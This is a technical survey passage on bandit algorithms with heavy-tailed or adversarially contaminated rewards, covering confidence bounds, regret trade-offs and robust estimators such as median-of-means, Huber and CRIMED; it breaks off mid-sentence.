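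Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, bound how often the KL_inf index plays suboptimal arms when rewards are heavy-tailed with a bounded moment. As the horizon T grows, the probability that the i-th best arm receives more than x plays falls at least about as fast as x^(−(i−1)), for x from slightly above log T up to nearly T. The exponent is i − 1 because all i − 1 better arms have to look bad at the same time.

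The proof for Robust UCB with δ = t^(−3) gives a similar bound that holds for every T. If the worse arm receives x > u plays, a confidence bound must have failed in round x or later, and the probability of such a failure is at most about 2/x. In the worked example with Catoni's estimator, the worse arm therefore receives at least 5,000 of the 10,000 plays in at most about 0.04% of runs.

Panda and Agrawal show that their bound does not in general match Fan and Glynn's lower bound for heavy-tailed rewards. For example, if the best arm always gives a reward of 1, its early rewards can never be unusually low, and the lower bound does not limit how fast the probability of large regret falls. They leave open how heavy the regret tail of the KL_inf index is when only a moment bound is available.

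## Choosing when the tail parameters are unknown

Robust UCB computes its confidence widths from the tail exponent r and the moment bound v, but a learner seldom knows either. Estimating them from the rewards seen so far is unreliable because both depend on rare values that may not have appeared yet. Suppose an arm has given a reward of 0 in each of its first 1,000 plays. It may always give 0, or it may give 1 million with probability 1 in 100,000 and 0 otherwise. The second kind of arm has a mean of 10 and a variance of about 10 million, but 99% of the time it gives only zeros in 1,000 plays. The sample variance is then 0, so a width computed from it would also be 0.

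### No interval from data alone

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that this difficulty affects every method. For any rule that turns a sample into an interval with finite ends, there are distributions with finite variance for which the interval contains the mean with probability arbitrarily close to 0.

Without a bound on the tails, no rule can guarantee that a finite confidence interval will usually contain the mean. Suppose a rule works well on 1,000 observations from some distribution. Now suppose the distribution changes so that it produces a huge value h with probability one in a million. A sample contains no h 99.9% of the time, so the rule almost always returns the same interval as before. But the mean has moved by about h/1,000,000, and a large enough h puts it outside nearly all of those intervals.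 The rule's interval then contains the new mean in little more than 0.1% of samples. The same argument rules out a finite upper limit alone, which is all the UCB rule needs.

*Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) describes the result as ruling out any bounded interval unless the distribution is restricted in some way. The central limit theorem does not help, because the sample size it requires depends on the unknown distribution.

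### The effective sample size

*Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) measures how much restriction an interval needs when the variance σ² is finite but unknown. The measure, α, is the largest number such that values within √(nα/log(1/δ)) standard deviations of the mean contribute at least a fraction α of the variance. When α is near 1, moderate values account for most of the variance, so it can be estimated from a sample. Most of the variance comes from values that a sample of size n may not contain when α is near 0. For the rare-payout option and δ = 0.05, α jumps from 0.001 to 1 at about 3,000 observations, the sample size needed to include a payout with 95% probability.

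Their interval starts from a median-of-means estimate. The analyst computes the average squared distance from this estimate in each of a number of blocks proportional to log(1/δ), and takes the median of these averages as the variance estimate. Values too rare to appear in most blocks do not affect this median, so it can fall as low as ασ²/4. With high probability it falls no lower and does not exceed 10σ². The analyst therefore assumes a lower limit α₀ on α and divides by it. The half-width is

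5σ̂√(log(1/δ)/(nα₀)),

where σ̂² is the variance estimate. The interval is about as long as one from nα₀ observations with a known variance, and Hammouda and colleagues call nα the effective sample size. When only a moment of order 1 + r is finite, a similar construction gives a length of order v^(1/(1+r)) × (log(1/δ)/(nα₀))^(r/(1+r)), with α redefined through that moment.

The analyst cannot estimate α₀ from the data. Hammouda and colleagues prove that any interval that is valid whenever α ≥ α₀ must have a length of the order given by α₀, even when the sample comes from a much better-behaved distribution. Their proof compares two distributions that are the same Gaussian except for a share log(1/δ)/n of the probability, which one puts at a distant value and the other at 0. For n = 200 and δ = 0.05, this share is 1.5%, or three observations on average. With probability about 5%, a sample contains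 no observations from this share, and the two distributions cannot be told apart.

In the simulations on asymmetric mixtures, Student's t interval and an interval by Devroye and colleagues both missed the mean too often when α was small. The new interval, calibrated once on well-behaved data and always computed with α₀ = 0.25, kept its coverage even at α = 0.1, where the theorem does not apply with that α₀.

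### Slightly more than logarithmic regret

A bandit learner without a moment bound must also give up either logarithmic regret or consistency, which means regret that grows more slowly than every positive power of T on each problem in a class. Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues (2020) prove in *Bandit algorithms* that any algorithm consistent for all sub-Gaussian rewards, all bounded rewards, or all rewards with some finite moment of order above 1 must have regret that grows faster than log T on every problem in that class. This is because the Burnetas–Katehakis lower bound, log T/KL_inf, becomes infinite when no limit on the tails is known. A UCB rule that achieves logarithmic regret for a stated σ can therefore have regret of order T^a, for some a > 0, if the true σ is larger.

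Their remedy multiplies the log t in the confidence width by a function f(t) that grows to infinity more slowly than any power of t. For light-tailed rewards, the learner adds √(f(t) log t/s) to the average of s rewards. If the rewards are sub-Gaussian, the regret from an arm with gap Δ is at most 4f(T) log T/Δ + 4Δ once T is large enough. Choosing f to grow slowly enough brings this bound as close to logarithmic growth as desired. Two other versions handle heavy tails, one with a truncated mean and the other with median-of-means.

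The width reaches that of a rule with known σ only once f(t) exceeds 2σ². With f(t) = log t, this happens after about 3,000 rounds if σ = 2 but takes 5 × 10^21 rounds if σ = 5. A more slowly growing f improves the final rate but takes longer to exceed 2σ². Ashutosh and colleagues suggest adding a term based on a guess at σ, for example f(t) = 8σ² plus a slowly growing term, with the guess used for σ. The width is then large enough in the early rounds if the guess is good, and a wrong guess does no lasting harm.

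### The worst case and AdaR-UCB

The result above is for a fixed problem as T grows, whereas *(ϵ, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues, 2024) studies regret on the worst problem for a given T. If the learner knows r and a bound u on the raw moment E|X|^(1+r), the best possible worst-case regret is of order K^(r/(1+r)) (uT)^(1/(1+r)). The paper proves that no learner can achieve this rate for every u without knowing u.

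The proof uses two problems with two arms each. For finite variance, let Δ = 0.5. In the first problem, arm 1 always gives a reward of 0, and arm 2 gives 2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so arm 2 has mean 0.5 and second moment 1. In the second problem, only arm 1 changes. It now gives 10,000 with probability 1/10,000 and 0 otherwise, so it has mean 1 and second moment 10,000. To tell the problems apart, a learner must play arm 1 about 10,000 times, which adds about 5,000 to its regret in the first problem. A learner who knew that u = 1 could stop playing arm 1 after a few dozen plays.

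For bounds u < u′, regret divided by the problem's own u^(1/(1+r)) must be at least a constant times (u′/u)^(r/(1+r)²) × T^(1/(1+r)) on one of the two problems. With finite variance, the factor that depends on the bounds is the fourth root of u′/u, so it reaches 10 only when the bounds differ by a factor of 10,000. Not knowing r increases regret by a factor of at least T^(1/16) for some pair of exponents, or about 2.4 at a million rounds, ignoring constants. These results show that no learner can fully match the known-parameter rate, but they leave open how much worse the best learner must be.

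Genalti and colleagues recover the known-parameter rate by restricting the best arm's tail. Their condition, called truncated non-positivity, is that for every M ≥ 0, the rewards larger than M in absolute value contribute at most 0 to the best arm's mean. Huang, Dai and Huang introduced a version for losses in 2022. At M = 0, the condition implies that the best arm's mean cannot be positive, so it suits problems that count losses as negative rewards, but an advertiser who earns rare large payouts cannot use it.

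The condition removes the need for a bias term. The rewards beyond M contribute at most 0 to the best arm's mean, so dropping them cannot push the expected estimate below the true mean. The upper bound on the mean is then

truncated mean + √(2V log(1/δ)/s) + 10M log(1/δ)/s,

where V is the sample variance of the truncated rewards. The learner can compute everything in it.

The threshold M also comes from data, a separate set of s rewards X′. It is the solution of

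Σ min(X′², M²)/M² = 5.8 log(1/δ).

Each reward beyond M adds 1 to the sum, so at most 5.8 log(1/δ) rewards can exceed M. With high probability, M is no larger than the threshold that Bubeck and colleagues compute from r and u. If the learner splits s rewards equally between the two tasks, the estimate's error is at most 8u^(1/(1+r)) (log(1/δ)/s)^(r/(1+r)), twice the bound for known parameters. The condition on the best arm is needed only to make the index computable, so this error bound holds without it.

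The resulting algorithm, AdaR-UCB, plays each chosen arm twice and uses one reward to compute M and the other to estimate the mean. Its worst-case regret matches the known-parameter rate up to logarithmic factors. On a fixed problem, its regret for each arm is of order (u/Δ)^(1/r) log T, as when the parameters are known, plus a term Δ log T/P(X ≠ 0), because the equation for M has no solution until the arm has given enough nonzero rewards. Genalti and colleagues prove that the best worst-case rate with known parameters is the same with and without the condition, so the condition does not in itself make the problem easier.

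### Symmetric rewards and resampling

Another way to avoid moment parameters is to assume that each arm's rewards are symmetric about their mean. Tamás, Szentpéteri and Csáji do this in *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, and build the upper bound from random sign flips using a method called resampled median-of-means.

To test whether θ could be the mean, the learner subtracts θ from every reward, flips the sign of each difference at random, and adds θ back. If the reward distribution is symmetric and θ is its mean, the flipped sample has the same distribution as the real one. The learner makes m − 1 flipped samples, computes the median-of-means of each, and rejects θ if the real sample has the lowest median-of-means of the m samples. For every symmetric distribution and every sample size, the test rejects the true mean with probability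 exactly 1/m. The upper bound is the largest θ that the test does not reject, and a formula gives it without a search.

For example, suppose the rewards are 1, 2 and 6, with one block, and the learner compares all eight patterns of signs. For θ = 7 the differences are −6, −5 and −1, and flipping signs cannot lower their sum. The same holds for every θ above 6, so the learner rejects all of these values and the upper bound is 6. This bound has level 1/8, because three symmetric rewards all fall below their mean with probability 1/8.

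The bandit version, RMM-UCB, uses a failure probability of about 1/(t log² t) in round t. This requires generating at least t log² t samples per arm, or about 48,000 at round 1,000 and 850,000 at round 10,000, so the method needs fewer assumptions but more computation. On a fixed problem, its regret depends on Δ and the moment in the same way as that of Robust UCB, but with log² T instead of log T. For variance 1, Δ = 0.5 and T = 10,000, the bound on plays of the worse arm exceeds the number of rounds.

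Tamás and colleagues simulated two arms whose rewards followed a symmetrised Pareto distribution with tail index 1.15, so only moments of order below 1.15 are finite. They averaged the regret over 100 runs. With a gap of 0.1, RMM-UCB had lower regret than six competitors, including versions of Robust UCB that were given the exact moment bound. The six performed about equally. With a gap of 0.5, RMM-UCB was again best, but two other methods came much closer than the rest. The simulated rewards were exactly symmetric, which favours RMM-UCB. The method fails on the rare-payout option, because after 100 zeros its upper bound is 0 although the mean is 1.

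Genalti and Metelli (2025), in *Open Problem*, noted that none of the known conditions is weaker than all the others. They asked what a learner can achieve with no condition at all, and which condition is needed to match the rates possible when the tail parameters are known. Two papers from the second half of 2026 answer most of these questions.

### The price of assuming nothing

*Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, which Genalti and Metelli posted in July 2026, settles the case without extra conditions. It shows that a learner who does not know u must trade its worst-case regret against its regret on easy problems.

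In the finite-variance case, suppose an arm has returned 0 in all of its N plays. An arm that returns √(uN) with probability 1/N and 0 otherwise has second moment u and mean √(u/N), and it returns only zeros in N plays about 37% of the time. A learner that knows u can drop the arm once √(u/N) is clearly below the best rival's mean. If u is unknown, no N is large enough to rule out that the arm is the best, because u may be so large that the arm's mean exceeds any rival's. In that case, a learner that drops the arm after N plays loses about T√(u/N), or T/√N in units of √u. Keeping the worst-case regret at W√u therefore takes at least about N = T²/W² plays of every arm that looks poor, including those that are in fact poor. For general r, Genalti and Metelli prove that N × W^((1+r)/r) is at least of order T^((1+r)/r).

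The table gives this trade-off for finite variance and T = 1,000,000, without constants.

| Worst-case regret, in units of √u | Plays of a worse arm on an easy problem |
|---|---|
| T^0.5 = 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| T^0.6 ≈ 4,000 | 63,000 |
| T^(2/3) = 10,000 | 10,000 |
| T^0.75 ≈ 32,000 | 1,000 |
| T^0.9 ≈ 250,000 | 16 |

With a known variance bound, a learner can achieve worst-case regret of order √T and still play poor arms only a logarithmic number of times on easy problems. Without one, a learner that keeps √T regret must play poor arms in a constant share of all rounds. The natural compromise is order T^(2/3) for both worst-case regret and the number of plays of poor arms. This is worse than for bounded rewards with an unknown range, where worst-case regret of order √T is still achievable.

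The algorithm that attains the trade-off, up to logarithmic factors, is simple. AdaR-ETC (ETC stands for explore-then-commit) plays all arms in rotation for a fixed number of rounds, computes a median-of-means estimate for each, and plays the arm with the highest estimate until the end. Committing requires only a comparison of estimates, with no confidence width, and median-of-means needs neither r nor u. At finite variance, the balanced version explores for

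K × ⌈8 log(KT³)⌉ + K^(1/3) T^(2/3)

rounds, rounded up, and uses ⌈8 log(KT³)⌉ blocks per arm. With two arms and a million rounds, it plays each arm 6,638 times and splits the rewards into 338 blocks of 19. A poor arm with gap 0.5 costs about 3,300 in regret. Robust UCB with Catoni's estimator and v = 1 has a regret guarantee of about 1,300 on the same problem.

The logarithmic factors are large at this horizon. The standard median-of-means bound for blocks of 19 keeps the error of each estimate below 0.46σ, so it guarantees the right choice only for gaps above 0.92σ. The worst-case bound is therefore nearly as large as the trivial one. If the block averages are close to Gaussian, the typical error is only about 0.016σ, and the algorithm performs far better than the worst-case bound.

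If r is also unknown, only the length of the exploration phase has to be chosen differently. Genalti and Metelli use the length that is right for r = 1. The next table shows the resulting exponent of T in the worst-case regret.

| Tail exponent r | r and u known | Only r known | Neither known, tuned to r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

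They prove that no learner can improve the last column by more than logarithmic factors while keeping the exponent 2/3 at r = 1. An analyst who fears very heavy tails can tune the algorithm to a smaller r. The algorithm then explores longer, and its regret keeps the rate for that r even if the true tails are lighter. No choice works for all r at once. For every horizon T, some r is so small that the regret is proportional to T, although for each fixed r the regret eventually grows more slowly than T. AdaR-ETC also requires T in advance.

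### Visible tails

The rest of the open problem is to find the weakest condition that restores the known-parameter rates. *Visible Tails* (Do and Nguyen, 2026) gives an answer based on comparing the part of the mean that a sample misses with the spread of the part it contains.

Take the best arm's distribution and remove any set of rewards with total probability p, where p is at most some limit q. Let b = E[(X − μ) · 1(X removed)], the amount by which the removed rewards lift the mean, and let V be the variance of the remaining rewards multiplied by 1 − p. The distribution is visible with constants a and q if, for every such set,

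b ≤ a√(pV).

After about 1/*p* plays, the learner has typically seen none of the removed rewards, and the average of the others has a standard error of about √(*pV*). The condition limits the part of the mean hidden from the learner to *a* times this standard error. A width based on the observed spread, multiplied by a suitable constant, therefore covers the hidden part too.

Only the best arm has to satisfy this condition, and only in one direction. Rare large losses make b negative, which the condition allows. A constant reward is visible with a = 0, and every symmetric distribution with a finite mean is visible with a close to 1 and q = 1/4. The rare-payout option is not visible for any q of 0.001 or more, because removing the payouts leaves a variance of 0 and a hidden mean of about 1. Shifting all rewards by a constant can break truncated non-positivity but not this condition. A version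 based on raw moments covers every distribution that satisfies truncated non-positivity, every symmetric distribution, and Pareto rewards whose tail index is bounded away from 1.

The algorithm, VT-UCB (visible-tail UCB), receives a, q and the horizon T. It sets ℓ = 24 log T, rounded up, and computes an arm's index as follows:

1. Play the arm about 32 log T times and take the median Z of these pilot rewards, which serve no other purpose.
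2. Collect at least 2ℓ/q new rewards. Of the n collected so far, discard the ℓ that lie furthest from Z.
3. From the rest, compute the average, the mean squared distance V̂ from Z, and the largest distance M̂ from Z.
4. Set ŵ = √(2V̂ℓ/n) + 9ℓM̂/n. The index is the average plus 3(1 + a)ŵ.

In the margin 3(1 + a)ŵ, the 3ŵ term covers sampling error and the 3aŵ term covers what trimming may have hidden. An inaccurate Z on the best arm is harmless, because measuring spread from the wrong centre only makes V̂ larger.

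### What the visibility guarantee costs

Do and Nguyen prove that if the best arm is visible, VT-UCB plays a worse arm with standard deviation σ and gap Δ at most

log T × (40 + 50/q + (4000(1 + a)σ/Δ)²)

times in expectation. If the worse arm has infinite variance, the same algorithm satisfies a similar bound at every r for which the arm's moment is finite, without knowing r. Apart from constants, this is the known-parameter rate.

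The theorem's constants are so large that it is of little practical use. With σ = 1, Δ = 0.5, a = 0 and q = 1/4, the bound at a million rounds is about 880 million plays, compared with 2,650 for Robust UCB with Catoni's estimator and v = 1. The bound exceeds the number of rounds until about round 1.3 billion. The proof accounts for part of this, but the index is also wide. With a = 1 and Gaussian rewards of variance 1, the margin 3(1 + a)ŵ takes about 280,000 plays to fall to 0.5, compared with about 660 for the margin in Robust UCB. For Pareto rewards with a tail index between 1.5 and 2, Do and Nguyen establish visibility with a ≈ 48 and q = 1/2313. At a million rounds, step 2 then requires about 1.5 million plays of each arm.

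Conversely, suppose a learner plays a worse arm at most log T × (C₀ + (C₁σ/Δ)²) times whenever the best arm pays a constant reward. If an arm's distribution is not visible with a = 4C₁ and q = min(1/(8C₀), 1/2), then the learner has regret of order T^(1−η), for some η below 1, on a problem in which that arm is the best.

The proof removes the rare large rewards from the good arm to create a poorer arm, and sets a constant rival halfway between the two means. Because of its guarantee, the learner soon abandons the poorer arm. With probability of order T^(−η), the good arm produces none of the removed rewards in that time, so the learner abandons it too. One example is the rare-payout option against a sure 0.5. There, a learner that drops a constant 0 after at most 40 log T plays has η = 0.08 and a regret of at least about 41,000 over a million rounds.

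Any learner with logarithmic regret for all visible best arms must also have C₁ ≥ √(a² + 2) and C₀ of order at least 1/q. The constants in VT-UCB's guarantee match these lower bounds in their dependence on a and q, but for a = 0 the proved C₁ is 4,000 and the lower bound is 1.4. The number of plays grows with the square of C₁, so the numbers of plays implied by these two values differ by a factor of 8 million.

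Logarithmic regret can also be a weak guarantee. VT-UCB has logarithmic regret even when the worse arms have no finite moment of order above 1, but the factor in front of log T may grow exponentially in 1/Δ. In one family that Do and Nguyen construct, the worse arm usually gives a higher reward than the best one and has a lower mean only because of rare large losses. For a gap of 0.02, the leading term of their lower bound is tens of millions times log T. The bound applies to every learner that has logarithmic regret on all problems with finite means in this visibility class.

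The constants a and q still have to come from outside the data, since they describe rewards that may not have appeared. Do and Nguyen prove that a learner that does not know a and q cannot have logarithmic regret on every problem with a visible best arm. Such a learner can let a and 1/q grow slowly with time and restart the algorithm at intervals. Its regret guarantee is then worse by a factor that grows without limit but as slowly as the analyst likes, much as in the method of Ashutosh and colleagues. The guarantee holds only once the assumed a and 1/q exceed their true values.

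## Choosing among options when rewards are contaminated

In the contaminated bandit problem, each play of an arm earns a reward from the arm's true distribution, but with probability ε the learner sees an arbitrary value instead. The learner's regret, or the quality of its final choice, is measured using only the true distributions, because a false record does not change the reward itself. For example, a clinic that mistypes a patient's blood pressure still wants the treatment with the best true results.

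### The effective gap

However often the learner plays arm i, it can know the arm's median only up to an unavoidable bias U_i. An adversary who wants to hide the best arm lowers that arm's observed median by its bias U* and raises the observed median of a worse arm i by U_i. Altschuler and colleagues call the remaining difference the effective gap:

Δ̃_i = Δ_i − U* − U_i,

where Δ_i is the difference between the true medians.

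Suppose arm 1's rewards are uniform on [0, 1] and arm 2's are uniform on [0.3, 1.3]. The medians are 0.5 and 0.8, so the gap is 0.3. With ε = 0.1, an oblivious or prescient adversary can shift each median by 0.056, which leaves an effective gap Δ̃ of 0.19. A malicious adversary, who can choose which genuine values to replace, can shift each median by 0.1, which leaves an effective gap of 0.1. The required number of samples grows like 1/Δ̃², so it rises by a factor of about 2.5 with an oblivious or prescient adversary and about 9 with a malicious one.

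| Contamination fraction ε | Effective gap, oblivious or prescient | Factor on samples | Effective gap, malicious | Factor on samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.290 | 1.07 | 0.28 | 1.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.247 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.189 | 2.5 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.15 | 0.124 | 5.9 | 0 | impossible |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 36 | below 0 | impossible |

At ε ≈ 0.23, an oblivious adversary can make the observed rewards of both arms uniform on [0, 1.3], which makes it impossible to identify the better arm. A malicious adversary can make the arms indistinguishable even at ε = 0.15, by moving half of arm 1's rewards below 0.3 into [1, 1.3] and half of arm 2's rewards above 1 into [0, 0.3].

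Contamination can leave the observed medians in the right order, for example when the true distributions differ only by a shift and a faulty instrument produces the same kind of false values for every arm.

### Successive elimination with sample medians

The simplest method is to play every arm equally often and choose the arm with the highest sample median. In the uniform example with clean data, the error bound for the sample median guarantees the right choice with probability 95% after about 390 plays of each arm. At ε = 0.1, the same guarantee requires about 980 plays of each arm, or 3,830 against a malicious adversary.

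With many arms, this method wastes plays on arms that are clearly poor. Successive elimination, which Even-Dar and colleagues designed for clean rewards, plays each remaining arm once per round and drops any arm whose estimate is more than 2w below the highest estimate. The width w is the random part of the error bound, which shrinks like 1/√r (up to a logarithm) after r rounds. With K arms, the learner computes w in round r at failure probability 6δ/(π²Kr²), so the failure probabilities over all arms and rounds add up to δ.

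Altschuler and colleagues show that the method still works when each estimate also has a bias. If all the error bounds hold, the best arm's estimate is at least its true median minus (U* + w), and arm i's estimate is at most its true median plus (U_i + w). Arm i can therefore lead the best arm by at most 2w − Δ̃_i, which is less than the 2w lead needed to eliminate it, so the best arm always survives. The best arm leads arm i by at least Δ̃_i − 2w, so arm i is eliminated once w falls below Δ̃_i/4.

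The elimination threshold has no bias term, so the learner gets no warning if an effective gap is negative. At ε = 0.25 in the uniform example, an adversary can move the observed medians to 0.667 for arm 1 and 0.633 for arm 2. With enough data, the learner then almost certainly drops arm 2, the better arm.

The error bound for the median holds only from a certain sample size, so the learner starts by playing each arm a fixed number of times. The total number of samples is then of order

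Σ (1/Δ̃_i² + N) log(K/(δΔ̃_i)),

up to further logarithmic factors, where the sum runs over the worse arms and N accounts for the initial plays. The learner has to know an upper limit on ε, a bound on each arm's median absolute deviation, and the number B that limits how flat the distributions are near their medians.

Altschuler and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least about Σ log(1/δ)/Δ̃_i² samples on some problems, so successive elimination is optimal up to logarithmic factors. They start from a clean problem whose minimum sample count is known and treat its distributions as contaminated versions of others whose medians lie further apart. The effective gaps of the contaminated problem then equal the ordinary gaps of the clean one, so a method that needed fewer samples on the contaminated problem would also need fewer than the known minimum on the clean one.

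### Why Median Elimination fails

Other methods for clean rewards save a logarithmic factor by not always keeping the best arm. Median Elimination discards the half of the arms with the lowest estimates in each round. It may discard the best arm as long as one almost as good remains, and it keeps the total loss over all rounds below the allowed error.

Contamination biases every comparison, so the losses do not shrink from round to round. Suppose three arms have rewards uniform on intervals of length 1, with medians 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and let ε = 0.1. An adversary can then hide any gap below 0.11. It can make the 0.7 arm look better than the 0.8 arm in one round, and the 0.6 arm look better than the 0.7 arm in a later round. The learner may therefore end up with the 0.6 arm, although a direct comparison with the 0.8 arm would have ruled it out because the gap is 0.2.

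Bozgan and Tekin extend the median approach to arms with several objectives, such as a drug's benefit and its safety. The learner looks for every arm that no other arm beats on all objectives. If every median has the same unavoidable bias U, an adversary can hide that one arm beats another on all objectives unless the better arm wins by more than 2U on each.

### Finding the highest mean

The effective gap also applies to means if the analyst can bound the tails. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses successive elimination with a trimmed mean for sub-Gaussian rewards. For such rewards, the unavoidable bias is of order σε√log(1/ε), and the number of samples again depends on the effective gaps.

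The second algorithm compares the arm that currently looks best with the arm whose confidence interval overlaps the first arm's interval the most. It plays whichever of the two has the wider interval and stops when the intervals no longer overlap. It also plays every arm at least √t times by round t because, as with Median Elimination, the effective gaps are not additive.

The error bound for a trimmed mean that removes a share ε/2 of the data at each end is flawed. If a share ε of the rewards is false and all the false values are very large, half of them remain in the average and can move it by any amount. To be safe, the learner has to trim slightly more than ε at each end.

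The bound also requires at least (2/α²) log(1/δ) plays of each arm, where α is the share trimmed at each end. This ensures that the random number of false values does not exceed the number trimmed. At δ = 0.05, the requirement is about 600 plays for α = 0.1 and 60,000 for α = 0.01, so cleaner data, which allow less trimming, appear to need more plays. A learner with nearly clean data can reduce the requirement by trimming more than necessary, but this increases the bias.

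In Q-learning, too, the number of false values is random. Maity and Mitra solve this problem by multiplying the contamination fraction they give their trimmed mean by 1.5. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) adapts the same estimator to batches of rewards. Its guarantee requires at least 2 log(8/δ) rewards per batch, or 32 for δ = 10^(−6).

### Regret when false rewards have no limit

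Altschuler and colleagues considered regret a poor goal under contamination because a single false reward could outweigh all the others in the total. Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022), in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, avoid this problem by counting only the true rewards, so regret has the same form as for clean rewards. Their example is a bee-keeper who chooses between treatments for varroa mites and counts the dead mites by hand. If the count followed a Poisson distribution with mean 100, its standard deviation would be 10, but in published field data the standard deviation exceeded 200. The bee-keeper cannot tell how much of this spread comes from heavy tails and how much from miscounting.

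Replacing the average with the median in the UCB rule does not make it robust to contaminated rewards. *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack* (Guan, Ji and colleagues, 2020) describes an adversary who replaces rewards from the best arm with enormous negative values. With probability ε, the first reward from that arm is false. The median of one observation is that observation, so the learner never plays the arm again. At ε = 0.05, this happens in one run in twenty.

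Their remedy is to make the learner play every arm at least b log t times by round t, after which the genuine rewards outnumber the false ones with high probability. The regret is then logarithmic, but b must be at least 2/(s − ε)², where s is a number for which the best arm's quantile at level 1/2 − s exceeds every other arm's quantile at level 1/2 + s. In the uniform example s has to be below 0.15, so at ε = 0.1 the learner needs more than 800 log t plays of each arm. By round 10,000 that is over 7,000 plays of each arm, so the guarantee is not useful at that horizon.

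Basu and colleagues' HuberUCB rule uses Huber's estimator. The estimator solves an equation like Catoni's, but an observation's influence grows in proportion to its distance from the estimate only up to a limit β, and is constant beyond it. β has to stay fixed because a limit that grows like √n, as Catoni's does, allows a constant share of false values to move the estimate further as data accumulate.

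For symmetric rewards with standard deviation σ and β = 4σ, their theorem guarantees logarithmic regret if

Δ(3/4 − ε) > 32σε.

This requires a gap above 0.43σ at ε = 0.01 and above 2.3σ at ε = 0.05. They also give pairs of arms that an adversary can make identical, but only for gaps up to 0.02σ and 0.11σ respectively, so their results don't settle the wide range of gaps in between. If the rewards may be asymmetric, the estimator has an additional bias of up to 2σ²/β, so with β = 4σ the gap must exceed σ even if no rewards are false.

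### The exact price for Gaussian rewards

Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), in *CRIMED*, close this range for Gaussian rewards with known variance and known ε < 1/2. The smallest gap that a learner can detect is

Δ_min = 2σΦ^(−1)(1/(2(1 − ε))),

where Φ^(−1) is the quantile function of the standard Gaussian distribution. This is twice the largest shift of the median, or 0.025σ at ε = 0.01 and 0.28σ at ε = 0.1. Below Δ_min, no learner can guarantee logarithmic regret.

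Above this threshold, the minimum number of plays of a worse arm is about log T divided by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, as for clean data, but the divergence is now between the contaminated distributions, with the false values that make the two arms hardest to tell apart. These false values limit how much evidence a single observation can provide. For σ = 1, a gap of 1 and ε = 0.1, the divergence falls from 0.5 to about 0.14, so the minimum number of plays rises from 2 log T to about 7 log T, or from 18 to 66 at T = 10,000.

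A larger gap helps only up to a point, because the divergence never exceeds (1 − 2ε) log((1 − ε)/ε). At ε = 0.1 this is 1.76, so the learner has to play even a very poor arm about 0.57 log T times. Basu and colleagues found the same limit for rewards with two possible values.

The CRIMED algorithm plays the arm with the smallest index. An arm's index is N times the divergence between the arm and the current leader, plus log N, where N is the number of times the arm has been played. The index is small if the learner has rarely played the arm or has little evidence against it. Before computing the divergence, the algorithm subtracts Δ_min from the arm's median. If the adversary has raised this median and lowered the leader's as far as possible, the subtraction restores the true gap.

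As T goes to infinity, the number of plays of each worse arm matches the lower bound exactly, for any ε < 1/2 and any gap above Δ_min. The theorem requires some forced plays at the start, though Agrawal and colleagues believe these are necessary only for the proof. They also prove that no valid confidence interval for the mean is possible without a limit on ε, answering the question Wang and Ramdas had left open.

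### Simulations and real data

Agrawal and colleagues simulated three Gaussian arms with means 0.8, 0.9 and 1 and standard deviation 0.5, in 100 runs of 10,000 rounds each. One reward in a hundred was false. In the harder settings, the false rewards were centred at 10 for the two worse arms and at −20 for the best one. With Gaussian false rewards, the observed means are then 0.89, 0.99 and 0.79, so the best arm looks worst. A version of the algorithm that used averages had regret that grew linearly with the number of rounds. CRIMED and HuberUCB both had logarithmic regret, and CRIMED's was lower. Results were similar when the false rewards came from a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. CRIMED did no worse without the forced plays.

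Basu and colleagues ran experiments with three arms at contamination levels ε = 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Robust UCB, with either a median-of-means or a Catoni-type estimator, had logarithmic regret on clean data but linear regret at the other two levels. They report logarithmic regret for HuberUCB at all three levels. These experiments do not test the theorem, because they used β between 0.1σ and 1.5σ and the theorem requires β to be at least 4σ.

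One of the problems used to test HuberUCB cannot be solved from the rewards alone. The two best arms succeed with probability 0.97 and 0.99. At ε = 0.03, the false rewards change the observed success rates to 0.971 and 0.960, so the second-best arm looks better. Clean arms with these success rates would produce the same data, but the learner should then choose the arm with 0.971. No learner that sees only the rewards can have logarithmic regret on both problems. HuberUCB also uses each arm's standard deviation, which for success-or-failure rewards depends on the true success rate and may reveal which arm is best. The test with Pareto rewards is more convincing because about 70% of the second-best arm's genuine rewards are below the smallest possible reward of the best arm.

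Two groups tested their algorithms on more than simulated rewards. Guan and colleagues ran their median rules on software-defined radios in a cognitive radio network, where devices choose their own channels. Unlike existing methods, the rules kept regret logarithmic under large false rewards. Mukherjee and colleagues used reader ratings from the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest and measurements of how strongly chemical compounds inhibit protein kinases, with an attack probability of 0.1. Their interval-based algorithm needed the fewest samples on both data sets.

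That algorithm led only when it used a narrower interval than the one in their theorem. With the proven interval, it needed more samples than successive elimination with the trimmed mean. On simulated Gaussian arms, successive elimination did slightly better with the median than with the trimmed mean, as expected for symmetric rewards. The two best means differed by 0.2, a gap that a worst-case adversary could hide at ε = 0.1 if the standard deviation were above about 0.7.

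### A budget for corruption

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme introduced another model in 2018, which limits the total amount of corruption instead of its frequency. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the adversary may change any of them as long as the changes add up to at most C over the whole run.

Averages are good enough here. After s plays, corruption can have moved an arm's average by at most C/s, so a learner who knows C can add C/s to the width in the UCB rule. The argument for clean rewards then bounds the plays of a worse arm by 32 log T/Δ² + 4C/Δ, plus a small constant, and the regret from that arm by

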